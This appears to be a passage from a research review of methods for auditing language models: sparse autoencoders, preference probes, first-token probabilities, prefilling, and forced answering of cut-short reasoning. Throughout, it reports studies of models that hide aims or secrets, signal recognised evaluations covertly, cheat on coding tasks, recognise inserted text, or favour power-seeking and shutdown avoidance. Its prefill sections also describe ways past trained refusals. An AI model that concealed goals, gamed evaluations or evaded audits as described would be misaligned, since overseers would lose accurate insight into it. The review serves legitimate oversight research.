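In the autoencoder study's fairer version of this task, an automated auditor had to discover the same kind of hidden aim in a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 without knowing what it was. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and no training data, and in under 3% with other tools. But the result depended on the layer. The successful autoencoder read activations from just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a related feature. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth used in the main evaluations, mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor without that earlier work would have to try several layers, and training an autoencoder for each takes a lot of compute.

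### A test with a known answer

None of these studies has an independent record of when the model suspected something. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create one. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on documents about fictional models that write "§" in their answers whenever they recognise an evaluation, and then trained it not to discuss tests or the symbol in its reasoning. When told in the prompt that it was one of these models, it wrote the symbol in 99.7% of answers on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and 14.8% of answers to real user conversations. The rate was 5.0% on harmful requests from HarmBench, but rose to 94.3% when the prompt also described the interaction as an evaluation.

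The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations earlier in the same response. They used ten probes, 22 scores based on the Jacobian lens, and *activation oracles*, which are models trained to answer questions about an activation. None of these methods predicted the symbol reliably.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) seems to conflict with this. It found that probes could distinguish evaluation from deployment in every model tested, ranking the two correctly more than 70% of the time at the best layer. But benchmark prompts differ from ordinary ones in format, so a probe can separate them without detecting any suspicion. An auditor needs to predict which prompts a particular model recognised as tests, which is harder.

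The negative result is limited because the researchers built their tools on the original model, applied them to the retrained one, and didn't test natural language autoencoders. The retrained model might also write "§" after anything that looks like an exam question, without any internal state that resembles a suspicion.

### A probe trained on choices

Preferences are easier to check than suspicions because a model's choices reveal them. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete, drawing the tasks from a pool of 6,000. They fitted a utility score for each task to these choices, then trained a linear probe to predict the score from activations at the end of the request.

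The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen on new tasks, and 0.834 and 0.872 on topics left out of the training data. A probe trained on another model's representation of the text did worse, so the subject of a task doesn't fully explain the result.

The probe's scores also changed with the model's character. The researchers wrote harmless counterparts to 500 harmful tasks and recorded the probe's scores on responses that carried out each task. With Gemma in its default character, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil character, they scored 1.15 points higher. The text-based probe scored the harmless tasks higher in both cases. Across prompts that made smaller changes, such as telling the model that it loved or hated cheese, the change in the probe's scores on related tasks had a correlation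 of about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices.

This allows a version of the predictive test. The default character's preferences were a misleading guide to the evil character's, with a correlation of −0.146. Although the probe was trained only on the default character, its predictions from the evil character's activations had a correlation of +0.243 with the evil character's preferences. The activations were therefore a better guide than earlier behaviour in a different role, although the probe's predictions explained only about 6% of the variation.

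To test causation, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task in a pair and subtracted it from the other's. Across 150 pairs, the chance that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1% with the strongest push against it to 99% with the strongest push towards it. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Across six other characters, the same direction moved the average chance from about 5% to 95%.

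In Gemma, the same direction predicts the model's choices and can change them, so internal state and behaviour agree. Agreement was easier to get in this experiment than it would be in an audit, because the probe learned from the model's own choices and the models had no obvious reason to conceal their preferences. The agreement also depends on the layer, since steering had its largest effect at layer 23 while the probe generalised best at layer 32.

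On Qwen, the steering methods the researchers tried had no comparable effect. When they fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it to be one, probes barely transferred between the default and sadistic models in either direction. A probe fitted to a model's normal character could therefore fail after a change in its weights, which is when an auditor would most want to know whether the model's preferences had changed.

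## What do first-token probabilities show that the written answer does not?

A researcher needs no probe or lens to read the first-token distribution, because it is an ordinary output of the network.

### From probabilities to a score

To get first-token probabilities, a researcher runs one forward pass on the prompt, up to the marker that opens the model's turn, and records the probabilities for the next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers usually compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and count the most probable letter as the model's answer, so nobody has to interpret any text.

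Suppose a question asks which of four household products gives off a poisonous gas when mixed with bleach. In this invented case, the model's distribution is:

| First token | Probability | Share among the letters |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 90% | – |
| "B" | 4% | 67% |
| "A" | 1% | 17% |
| "C" | 0.6% | 10% |
| "D" | 0.4% | 7% |
| All others | 4% | – |

The method records "B", with 67% confidence if the researcher rescales the letters' probabilities to add up to 100%. But the most likely first token is "I", which here begins "I can't help with that". A user would see a refusal about 90% of the time and a reply starting with "B" 4% of the time. The score shows which letter the model would write if it started with a letter, but not how likely it is to start with one. It would be the same if every letter were a thousandth as likely.

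The first token can also be ambiguous. "I" might begin "I believe the answer is B", and "A" might begin "A possible answer could be C" rather than select option A. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) call the second case misinterpretation in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*.

### The 2024 comparisons

First-token scoring suited older models, which were poor at following instructions and might continue a question with almost anything. Two studies tested whether it still suited models trained to follow instructions. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) compared first-token choices with written answers in six models, using MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 414 questions about public issues from American opinion surveys. For the survey questions, a classifier that agreed with human labels 99% of the time identified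 the option chosen in each written answer. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu et al., 2024) added Google's Gemma 7B. The MMLU results below come from prompts that asked for a single letter.

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
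| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 50.8% | 30.2% |

On the survey questions, the mismatch in Llama 2 fell from 66.2% at 7B to 13.3% at 70B. Refusals explained much of the mismatch. The 7B model refused about half of these questions and every MMLU question in the "moral scenarios" category, where first-token scoring still recorded a choice. But a considerable part of the mismatch had other causes, including reading the wrong position, since Llama 2 always began with a space and Gemma usually began with "Answer:". Wang, Hu and colleagues tried reading a later token in these two models, which made the results only slightly more stable.

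The first token was also more sensitive to the prompt's format than the written answer was. When Wang, Ma and colleagues included a sample question that ended in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's first-token choice was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when they only instructed the model to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the options. In the second study, typos and reordered options changed the written answers less than the first-token choices in every model except Mistral 7B, where both were about equally stable.

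### What later work has changed

The problem has persisted in some newer models. Cappelletti and colleagues checked how often the likeliest token in the *whole vocabulary* was a valid answer letter. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, this was only 9.5% of the time, but it rose to 99.3% when they started the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". This use of a prefill is harmless, but it worked less well for Phi-4, which reached only 41.2% with the same words.

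Even without the prefill, first-token scoring gave Llama 3.1 8B an accuracy of 63.1%, so the ranking of the option letters reflected real knowledge on many questions where the model was about to write something else. The ranking can therefore be informative even when the options have a low total probability, but it is then a poor guide to what a user would see.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found cases in *Scoring the Wrong Question* where even the ranking was useless. Their prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of a hundred readers with only a short note about the passage would answer correctly, and offered five numbers from 10 to 90. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of almost 100% and the five numbers together about 5 in a trillion, because it was answering the quoted question first. Across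 three Qwen3 models, scores based on the five numbers' rescaled probabilities ranked readers who answered correctly above those who didn't 49% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", this rose to 62%.

The models' full written forecasts did worse than these prefilled scores. Qwen3-14B wrote "70" for 232 of 240 passages, so its written answers were almost useless for telling the passages apart. But a model that always writes "70" can still give "50" a higher probability on hard passages than on easy ones, and the written answer does not show that difference.

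Guo and colleagues recommend checking such a score before relying on it by adding up the options' probabilities, looking at the most likely token overall, and letting the model continue from that token. The options must also start with different tokens, which they don't always do. Guo and colleagues cite *Mind the Gap* (2025) as finding that accuracy can change by up to 11% depending on whether the software treats the space before a letter as part of the letter's token.

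### Confidence in an opening word

A first-token probability of 99% does not necessarily mean the model is confident in its answer. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, tested this on maths problems, where a reply usually opens with a word like "First" or "Let". They ranked the possible openings by probability, forced the model to start with one of them, and let it finish normally.

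On school-level problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 99.5% and the 20th-ranked token about 1 in 3 million. It solved 96.66% of problems when its answer began with the top-ranked token and 96.63% when it began with the 20th. The model's strong preference for one first token had almost no bearing on whether it would reach the right answer.

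The result was less clear in other models. In Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 90.1%, so errors nearly tripled. In the base version of Gemma 4 31B, before instruction tuning, the probabilities were less concentrated and accuracy fell from 70% to 55%. An opening's probability therefore predicted success to some extent in the base model, but hardly at all in the tuned one. Kim and No point out that a common form of reinforcement learning may contribute to this, because it gives every token in a successful reply the same credit, including the opening word. A common opening is therefore rewarded often, whether or not it helped.

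When the first token is the answer, its probability can be more useful. *First Token Probability Guided RAG for Telecom Question Answering* (2025) reports that accuracy on multiple-choice questions was higher when this probability was higher. Even then, the probability is not a degree of belief. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues told GPT-4o that someone had drawn a marble from a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The model gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, although the chance of drawing red was 50.3%. The 99.7% is an accurate forecast of what GPT-4o would write, and always naming the likelier colour is a sensible way to guess, but it doesn't show that the model was nearly certain the marble was red.

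### Behaviour too rare to sample

The best case for output probabilities concerns behaviour that a tester would probably never see. If a model does something with probability *p*, the chance that it never happens in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To see it at least once with 95% confidence, a tester needs

*n* ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.1%, this gives 2,995 runs. Measuring the rate with a standard error of a fifth of its true value would take about 25,000. If the behaviour is a single first token, one pass through the network gives its probability directly. This let Pearson-Vogel and colleagues detect a tiny rise in the probability of "yes" after they injected a concept.

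*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single answer can miss. The researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests without any tricks. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it chose the likeliest token at every step. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automated judge labelled the replies, and with so many samples, even rare mistakes could inflate the results. A judge that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 at random would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests, even if none were harmful. The lower figure for Olmo-3 suggests that this judge made such mistakes less often than that, at least on that model's replies.

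Sampling 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*. They

1. steered the model's activations to make a copy that gave harmful replies more often;
2. sampled replies from the copy;
3. weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy;
4. averaged the weights, counting harmless replies as zero.

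If the original would write a certain harmful reply once in a million runs and the copy once in a hundred, that reply has a weight of 0.0001. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

The estimates depended heavily on wording. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply to one request was about 1 in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases. A precise probability for one prompt can therefore be a very poor estimate of the model's disposition across prompts.

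### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how bad the worst of many untested prompts would be. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a Claude model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions. They then computed each prompt's probability of producing one fixed sentence containing the information by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens.

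Their forecast uses only the ten highest probabilities in a test set of 100 to 1,000 prompts. It assumes that log(−log *p*) falls linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so under this assumption it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts increases tenfold. The forecast is about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

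For sets of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, the forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 50. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test prompts was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the first method.

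Jones and colleagues also varied the system prompt, again using up to 100,000 versions, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability of the misaligned option with an average error of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points in the most important case, where no test prompt had made that option the more likely one. They acknowledge that choices on such questions may not match what a model does in open-ended tasks.

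These forecasts do better on the predictive test than a count of final answers could. If every answer in a small test is safe, the count of unsafe answers is zero for every prompt, even though the probability of an unsafe answer may differ between prompts by a factor of a million. But the test prompts came from the same source as the prompts used to make the forecasts, and Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens if real users start asking in new ways.

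Newer methods try to reach rarer events or avoid the need for an unsafe copy. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated how often a random input would make a given token the most likely one, for rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for such inputs often found none and returned zero, while an existing method that recombined parts of activations tended to overestimate. The experiments used models with one to four layers, so it is unclear how well these methods would work in large models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model. It uses the model's internal representations to estimate which unfinished replies are closest to the rare event, and devotes more samples to those.

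### When the two readings should agree

First-token probabilities and written answers should agree if the answer options have nearly all of the probability, each option's first token can only mean that option, and the model answers before reasoning. When they disagree, the written answer is the better guide to what a user will typically see. Choosing the most probable option letter also discards refusals, which are part of how the deployed model behaves.

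For rare behaviour the full set of probabilities is the better guide, provided that it covers whole replies. The probability of a harmful reply is

the sum over all first tokens of P(first token) × P(harmful reply given that token)

Suppose a model opens 99.9% of its replies with "I" and 0.1% with "Sure". If it gives harmful help in 0.2% of the replies that open with "I" and 60% of those that open with "Sure", then about 0.26% of all its replies are harmful. More than three-quarters of those harmful replies would start with "I", so someone who watched only for "Sure" would miss most of them.

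A forecast also has to use the sampling settings of the deployed system. Many systems drop the least likely tokens, for instance by keeping only the smallest set that makes up 95% of the probability. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, found that this step changed the overall distribution only slightly. But in the example above, it would remove "Sure", and the rate of harmful replies would fall to 0.2%.

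Outside researchers often can't make such a forecast because they can't see the probabilities. According to *MORABLES* (2025), OpenAI's interface gave the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and the reasoning models in the study offered nothing similar. Without the probabilities, testers must sample many written answers. A tester who sees no harmful reply in 3,000 runs can rule out only rates above about 0.1% for the prompts and settings used.

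## What does a model reveal when the start of its answer is written for it?

A tester who samples answers may need thousands of runs to see an opening that the model rarely produces. With a prefill, the tester writes that opening and the model continues from it. The tester needs only an interface that accepts a partly written reply, not access to activations or probabilities.

### What a prefill changes

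When a tester prefills the start of a model's answer, the model generates only the rest. A model trained to keep a secret will normally open with a refusal when a user asks for it. If the tester has already written "My secret is:", naming something would finish the sentence more naturally than refusing.

A prefill therefore measures a conditional disposition, which is what the model would write given that its answer started this way. What that implies for ordinary use depends on how often the model would start this way by itself:

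P(behaviour) ≥ P(opening) × P(behaviour given that opening)

The right-hand side is a lower bound because other openings may lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a model names its secret in 95% of replies that start with "My secret is:", but would write those words itself only once in a million replies. The prefill shows only that users will see the secret at least about once in a million replies. The 95% matters more to an auditor who wants to know whether the model holds the information, and to a developer whose customers can write prefills themselves.

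### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared auditing methods on models whose secrets they knew, because they had fine-tuned each model to use a piece of information while denying that it had it. There were three kinds of model. The first, based on Gemma 2 9B, gave hints about a word such as "gold" without ever writing it. The second, also based on Gemma, gave advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) but claimed not to know the user's gender. The third, based on Llama 3.3 70B, followed an instruction written in the prompt in Base64, a text encoding, but refused to decode it.

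A smaller model acted as the auditor. It received one question, one reply and the output of one auditing method, then guessed the secret. In the results below, each question was a direct request for the secret. The figures for the hidden instruction are similarity scores for the best of five guesses, and the other figures are the share of guesses that were correct.

| What the auditor saw | Secret word | User's gender | Hidden instruction |
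|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reply only | 1.1% | 50.5% | 13.4% |
| Also the top words from the logit lens | 4.1% | 66.2% | 21.4% |
| Also the vocabulary words closest to the activations | 2.8% | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Also descriptions of active features | 1.4% | 87.0% | 26.3% |
| Also a prefilled reply | 4.3% | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| Also a user's message written by the model | 7.2% | 97.7% | 96.8% |

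The features came from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate components. For the last row, the researchers wrote a refusal for the model and then had it complete the *user's* next message, which might start "You're right, I am a:". The idea is that training to keep a secret mostly affects what the model writes as the assistant.

Prefills clearly beat the activation methods on two of the three secrets. But these questions put the activation methods at a disadvantage, because a model can refuse to name a word without using the word in its computation. When the auditor saw an ordinary request for a hint instead, the logit lens raised the auditor's success rate from 42% to 84%. Artificial models can also make activation methods look better than they are. In an earlier version of the study, the fine-tuning data contained little except the secret, which made the secret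 word unrealistically easy to read from activations. Cywiński and colleagues corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat.

The most instructive failure involved the secret word. After the prefill, the model rarely refused, but it named a wrong word, often "secret" itself. The prefill worked much more often when the researchers also asked for the word in another language, although that request achieved little on its own. They suspect that training suppressed the word's English token but left the concept intact. A model's confident answer to a prefill can therefore be wrong even when the model has the right word.

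Success also depended on the exact wording of the opening. Cywiński and colleagues tried ten similar openings on the gender model, and success ranged from 45% to 88%, with an average of 59%. If mistakes are equally common for men and women, the answer "female" after the best opening is about seven times as likely from a model trained on female users as from one trained on male users. After an opening with the average score, it is only 1.4 times as likely, which is very weak evidence. The researchers picked the best opening using a separate set of questions for which they knew the answers. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't do this, so the 95.5% in the table is probably too optimistic for a real audit.

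### Censored models

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese open-weight models whose developers train them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, so the researchers did not need to plant secrets. The models often refuse to answer questions on these subjects or give false answers, but they sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge.

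To score the answers, the researchers

1. generated 960 questions on 12 subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, 10 for choosing settings and 90 for the test;
2. had GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model of similar ability, answer each test question 20 times;
3. extracted individual facts from these answers, kept those that appeared at least three times, and had another model check them, which left over 1,500;
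4. collected ten answers per question from each censored model;
5. had a judge model rate each answer's honesty from 0 to 100 and decide whether it stated, omitted or contradicted each fact.

The table gives the honesty score, followed by the share of answers that contradicted at least one fact.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 43 / 37% | 17 / 45% |
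| Prefilled reply | 53 / 29% | 23 / 48% |
| Prefilled user's message | 38 / 41% | 16 / 15% |
| Plain-text completion | 63 / 17% | 35 / 29% |
| Sixteen truthful examples in the prompt | 66 / 21% | 26 / 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 94 / 4% | 94 / 4% |

In plain-text completion, the researchers dropped the chat format and put the question in a document. The document showed a censored AI dodging the question and stopped where an unbiased AI's answer would begin. In both models, this worked better than prefilling the reply. It also worked on much larger models, raising DeepSeek-R1's honesty score from 15 to 83 and Qwen3.5-397B's from 27 to 76.

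Prefilling the user's message, the best method for extracting planted secrets, did worse than simply asking. The smaller model tended to stop almost at once, which is why it contradicted so few facts. The larger model usually finished the user's message and then wrote a reply that was still censored. The method's success on planted secrets may therefore be partly due to how the experimenters trained the models that held them.

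A prefill can also produce new falsehoods. In the smaller model, slightly more replies contradicted a fact after prefilling, because the model refused less often (9% of the time, down from 18%). When it did answer, the share of answers with a contradiction hardly changed (55% before, 53% after).

To separate recovered knowledge from invention, Casademunt and colleagues pooled the ten answers to each question and counted a fact as recovered only if more answers stated it than contradicted it. Prefilled replies from the larger model recovered 77% of the facts and got 15% wrong, while those from the smaller model recovered 37% and got 36% wrong. When the smaller model's pooled answers supported or contradicted a fact, someone without the list of facts would have had roughly even odds of being misled.

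None of the methods gave the models any information about the censored subjects, so the correct facts had to come from the models themselves. Some of these facts are easy to guess, such as that people use candles to remember the dead of Tiananmen Square, but a model that links Liu Xiaobo's detention in 2008 to a manifesto called "Charter 08" almost certainly learned this in training.

An auditor who has no list of facts could ask the censored model to check itself. When the researchers showed each model its own ordinary answers as if another model had written them, the larger model told truthful answers from untruthful ones with a balanced accuracy of 86%, and the smaller model with 83%. GPT-4.1 mini scored 92% and 96%, respectively, on the same answers. The check is promising, but the researchers didn't apply it to prefilled answers, which may contain different kinds of error.

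### Does the prefill create what it seems to uncover?

A model with no secret would probably still supply a word after the prefill "My secret is:". A prefill can also supply an attitude. One that Casademunt and colleagues tried suggested that official accounts might hide information and then introduced "the true account". A model could continue with criticism of the Chinese government whether or not the criticism was true. Plain-text completion has the same problem, since it puts the model in the role of a character who disagrees with the censor.

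A neutral prefill reduces this problem. For the prefilled replies in the table, Casademunt and colleagues only turned the question into the start of a statement, so "How have human rights groups described the treatment of Falun Gong detainees?" became "Human rights groups have described the treatment of Falun Gong detainees". This opening adds nothing to the question, and it did better than the loaded opening on the ten questions used to choose settings. So at least the rise from 43 to 53 in the larger model doesn't depend on a hint about what to say. The further rise to 63 with plain-text completion could come from the hint, the missing chat format, or both.

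A second control is to give the same prefill to models without the secret. Cywiński and colleagues ran such a control for their activation methods. Words read from the original Gemma, which had not been trained for secrecy, did not help the auditor find the secret word, and lowered its success on hint requests from 42% to 19%. They report no equivalent for prefills. In the gender experiment, using two versions of the model partly makes up for this lack, because an opening that always produced "female" would be right for one version and wrong for the other, and would score 50%. The hidden instruction is a harder case because the original Llama model can already decode some Base64 and the encoded text is in the prompt. A prefill that starts to decode the text may only lead the model to continue a task it could already do. The result shows that a prefill easily overcomes the trained refusal,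 but it is poor evidence that prefills can find knowledge an auditor couldn't get elsewhere.

Gurnee and colleagues combined both controls when they prefilled "I" at the start of replies from a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. The Jacobian lens found words such as "secretly" in the cheating model but almost none of them in the baseline model, which got the same prefill, so the prefill alone can't have produced them. But these words were less common, on average, over the first 20 tokens the cheating model wrote itself, so even a one-word prefill can change how strong a signal looks.

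Checking answers against known facts works only when the test is about what the model knows. If a tester writes "I would rather be in charge because", a capable model will supply a reason, but the tester can't use known facts to check whether that reason reflects anything the model would act on. The closest equivalent to a fact check is to compare the continuation with what the model chooses when nobody has started its answer.

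### An unspoken "BUT"

Gurnee and colleagues made this comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked it to choose between two outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, in cases with no agreed right answer. Where the model had a clear preference, they prefilled its reply with the other option and applied the Jacobian lens just after the words "Option A" or "Option B".

"BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. It was much weaker in the base model (the version before post-training). It was also much weaker in three control conditions, where the prefill gave the option Claude preferred, a preference that obviously didn't fit a person described in the prompt, or a false statement such as a wrong capital city. Claude's preferred option was also prefilled, so the "BUT" wasn't a reaction to prefills in general.

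Claude did not write down any of this objection. In 88% of cases it argued for the option it had not preferred, and in 11% it ended its reply. In the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences. When the prefilled answer was a false statement or an ill-fitting preference, Claude argued for it only 3% of the time and otherwise nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

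So a prefilled model may correct a false fact and still defend a preference it doesn't have. A tester who saw only the prefilled replies would have got Claude's preferences backwards in most cases. The "BUT" was a better guide, although asking Claude to choose had already revealed its preferences. The lens would be more useful where a model's free answers are unavailable or unreliable, but nobody has yet shown that it works in those cases. The "BUT" could represent a conflict with the model's preference, or a counterargument that the model considered and left out. Removing its direction and checking whether Claude argued differently would help to distinguish these possibilities.

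### How well models recognise inserted text

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured *prefill awareness*, a model's ability to tell its own text from text that somebody inserted or edited. They used everyday choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters, so that a model wouldn't reject the inserted text merely because it was harmful. They kept only questions on which a model gave the same answer across seven wordings, and then inserted a passage that argued for one of the options. They measured *detection*, whether the model says, when asked afterwards, that the text was not its own, and *resistance*, whether its final answer moves away from the inserted position, with or without mentioning the insertion.

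Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the inserted passages that opposed its preference, depending on where they appeared, and never flagged its own text. It did best on inserted reasoning, detecting about 35% and resisting 49%. With the most explicit prompting, it detected 95%. However, warning models about prefills also made them flag more of their own text.

Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated across models and conditions (0.08). When the inserted text was the start of an answer, Opus 4.5 detected it but followed it in 28% of cases, and resisted it without detecting it in 12%. When the insertion was a whole earlier reply, those figures were 4% and 28%. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models detect it much more often but had little consistent effect on resistance, which depended mainly on whether the text opposed the model's preference.

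Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for a reaction that doesn't require the model to report anything. They measured the *entropy* of its next-token probabilities,

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

which is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. They gave five chat models one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and clearest at about 70 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B didn't show it.

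Part of the explanation is surprise. If *S* is how surprising the latest token was (minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it) and *H*′ is the entropy after reading it, they found that

(*H*′ − *H*) / *H* ≈ *a* · (*S* − *H*) / *H* + β

with *a* positive. A token that is more surprising than expected leaves the model less sure of what comes next. Steering the activations towards the model's internal representation of high surprise also raised the entropy, so surprise is at least partly a cause.

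Prefills can have this effect even when the text sounds like the model. When the chat version of Llama is asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, it settles on a narrow range of foods before it writes a word. The researchers prefilled its reply with "Haggis is", which the same model had written when asked to describe haggis. Entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when those words followed the request to describe haggis, and this held for all eight topics tested. The base model showed the opposite pattern.

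Llama could also report prefills when told to check for them, but it seems to use a separate mechanism for this. In five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 56% and 99%. After the answer was complete, Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the vectors stored for the user's question with those from the matching specific request. The text stayed the same, but the probability fell below 1% in four subjects and to 16% in the fifth. This suggests that the model compares its answer with what the question had led it to plan. The part of the change along the directions for surprise and entropy had no effect on the verdict. A model may therefore react to a prefill without being able to report it, which fits the weak link between resistance and detection in Claude. But these experiments used simple prompts and models well behind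 the current frontier.

### What recognition does to a test

If a model recognizes that it did not write the prefill, this has little effect on a test of its knowledge. When it supplies a correct and specific fact that was in neither the prompt nor the prefill, the fact came from the model. Recognition is a bigger problem for a test of what the model would do.

Some safety evaluations prefill a transcript in which the model has already begun a harmful action and check whether it carries on. If it stops because it treats the earlier steps as somebody else's, the result is little evidence of what it would do after taking those steps itself. In 88% of transcripts of this kind, Opus 4.5 said afterwards that it hadn't written the earlier messages. Discarding such runs weakens the evidence from a clean record, as does discarding runs where a model suspects a test. For example, if a model stopped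 in all of 100 runs but accepted the text as its own in only 12, counting only those 12 raises the 95% upper limit on its rate of carrying on from 3% to 22%.

The 88% figure may overstate the problem. Wang and colleagues had no comparable transcripts of Opus 4.5 misbehaving unprompted, so they couldn't measure how often it would disown its own harmful actions. On ordinary software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim work that had succeeded. Some answers also depended on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally left in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its verdict, and removing them changed the results.

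Reading the transcripts won't solve this, because models seldom mention an insertion unprompted. One test gave 14 models conversations that were the same apart from the replaced replies. Several models could tell original replies from replacements when asked, but only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned a replacement when told only to continue.

A prefill can also make a model look worse than it is. Opus 4.5 sometimes followed text it could tell it hadn't written, and Sonnet 4.5 argued for options it didn't prefer. Similarly, continuing a harmful transcript may show a readiness to complete any text the model is given. That readiness matters if attackers can write prefills, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would start on its own.

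Wang and colleagues advise evaluators to report detection and resistance separately and to make prefills more realistic. For instance, showing a model examples of its own writing to imitate produced insertions that it detected less often. But style had little effect on resistance, so a prefill that passes as the model's own work may still change how it behaves. Evaluators could check this more directly by sampling until the model writes a similar opening itself, then comparing what follows with what follows the prefill. This could take a very large number of samples for rare openings, which are the ones that make prefills attractive.

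## How early in its reasoning is a model's answer settled?

A reasoning model may write hundreds of sentences before it answers. Researchers can test what it would have answered earlier by ending the reasoning partway and prefilling the start of an answer, which is called *forced answering*. If the forced answer matches the eventual one, the answer may already be settled, meaning that nothing the model is likely to write next would change it, or it may be tentative, and later reasoning could still change it.

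### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used the method on a chat model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They

1. had the model write 100 samples of reasoning for each question, four sentences long on average;
2. cut each sample after every sentence, and also before the first;
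3. asked for the single most likely answer given what was left;
4. counted how often this matched the answer given after the complete reasoning.

They plotted the share of matches against the share of the reasoning the model had seen, and measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means the model would have given the same answer at every point. The area was 0.44 for algebra word problems, where having the full reasoning instead of none changed more than 60% of answers. It was 0.02 for easy school science questions, where the reasoning changed fewer than 10% of answers.

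Reasoning can change a model's answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, a logic question set, the area was the second largest (0.26), but reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one, probably because the larger model could more often answer without reasoning.

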